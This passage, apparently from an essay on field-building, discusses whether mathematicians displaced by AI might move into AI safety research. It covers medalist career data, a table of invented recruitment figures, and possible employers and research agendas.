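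The comparison may exaggerate the decline. Two of the six prizes, the Abel and the Wolf, usually go to people near the end of their careers. A brilliant young mathematician who became less productive at 45 was less likely to win either, so the contenders may include too many people who stayed productive. The publication records also cover only mathematics, so a medalist who moved to AI safety and wrote a lot there would appear to have slowed down.

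The pattern fits what Tsimerman did in July 2026 but not what he did before, when he was already moving away from number theory and had written about AI risk without the freedom a medal brings. He also went further than the typical medalist, who seems to try new subjects while holding a secure professorship. Only 52 people had won the medal by 2013, too few to predict what any one winner will do.

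The study is more useful as evidence about who is free to change fields. A mathematician with a secure post and a reputation can spend two years learning a new subject, while a postdoc who does so has fewer papers to show when applying for jobs. Safety organisations that want mathematicians might therefore do well to approach established professors, who can take leave, and to offer younger people contracts of several years so that they can make the same change.

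### Leaving mathematics and choosing safety

In the scoring model used earlier, worse prospects in mathematics lower the score of a mathematics job but don't change the scores of other jobs. A mathematician who loses faith in the profession therefore moves to whatever was already their second choice, which for many is probably finance, software or building AI that does mathematics. AI safety has to become more attractive, or at least better known, before it becomes the second choice of many more people.

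Suppose that 1,000 young mathematicians leave in a year, 5% of them to work on safety and 50% to work on capabilities. The table uses invented numbers to compare two ways of doubling the number who choose safety.

| Case | Leave mathematics | Join safety | Join capabilities work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Twice as many leave | 2,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Twice the share choose safety instead of capabilities | 1,000 | 100 | 450 |

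Both changes bring 50 more people into safety, but the first also brings 500 more into capabilities work, while the second brings 50 fewer. So field-builders shouldn't treat trouble in mathematics as good news in itself.

The two motives can reinforce each other. Someone who watches a model solve their thesis problem sees how capable these systems are, and may start to worry about more than their job. The forum post describes such a change. In 2025 the author's colleagues responded to talk of extinction with incredulous stares, and in 2026 they still stared but also asked what they should do. Private conversations with the author had persuaded about 20 acquaintances that the chance of a catastrophe was above 5%. They already trusted the author, so a stranger would probably have less success.

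The author wanted to persuade mathematicians not to join frontier labs before hearing the basic arguments about risk, a more modest aim than recruiting them to work on safety. That seems easier, because it doesn't require a safety job to exist. But it would help only if those who stayed away did something less harmful and the labs couldn't hire someone else instead.

One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether a person would still choose safety if they could have a secure career in mathematics. Tsimerman had tenure and the field's highest honour, so he could have stayed. His pessimism about mathematics complicates the answer slightly, because he may have expected the work to become pointless. A postdoc who takes a safety job with no other offers may be just as committed, but nobody can infer that from the choice.

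### What mathematicians could do in safety

In 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute hoped to recruit olympiad medalists to invent the mathematics of safe AI. According to a commenter on the forum post, it later mostly gave up hope of finishing that work in time.

Mathematicians now have more places to go besides the MATS theory track. The Alignment Research Center tries to predict what a neural network will do from its internal structure instead of by running it on many inputs. If this worked, it could reveal failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. ARIA, a British government research agency, funds work on mathematical foundations for safe AI, and a new organisation called Resolution has its own research agenda. Tsimerman's institute will presumably add posts too. *We Don't Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026) argues to a general audience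 that mathematics can explain AI systems precisely and rigorously.

This does not add up to many jobs, and some mathematicians doubt that the problems are ready to be worked on. A commenter on the forum post thought many were either too vague or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed. A problem about how an ideal agent should reason may take years of philosophical work to state precisely. People used to clear conjectures could find that frustrating, though those who prefer building theories may like it.

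Others object that mathematics has so far done more to make AI powerful than to make it controllable. A theory of how networks learn, like interpretability research, could also help engineers train stronger ones. This is a reason for mathematicians to choose problems carefully, for instance by preferring methods for checking finished models to methods for training them.

In August OpenAI hosted about 40 mathematicians for a day to discuss the future of their field, with Tsimerman and Bubeck among the organisers. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* reports that one possibility discussed was mathematicians moving into AI safety. OpenAI is an odd host for that discussion, since it competes to hire mathematicians and builds the systems that are displacing them. A university could hold a similar meeting and invite safety nonprofits and government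 institutes as well as the labs. It could also offer each mathematician who attended a paid three-month project on a safety problem, so they could try the work without giving up their posts.
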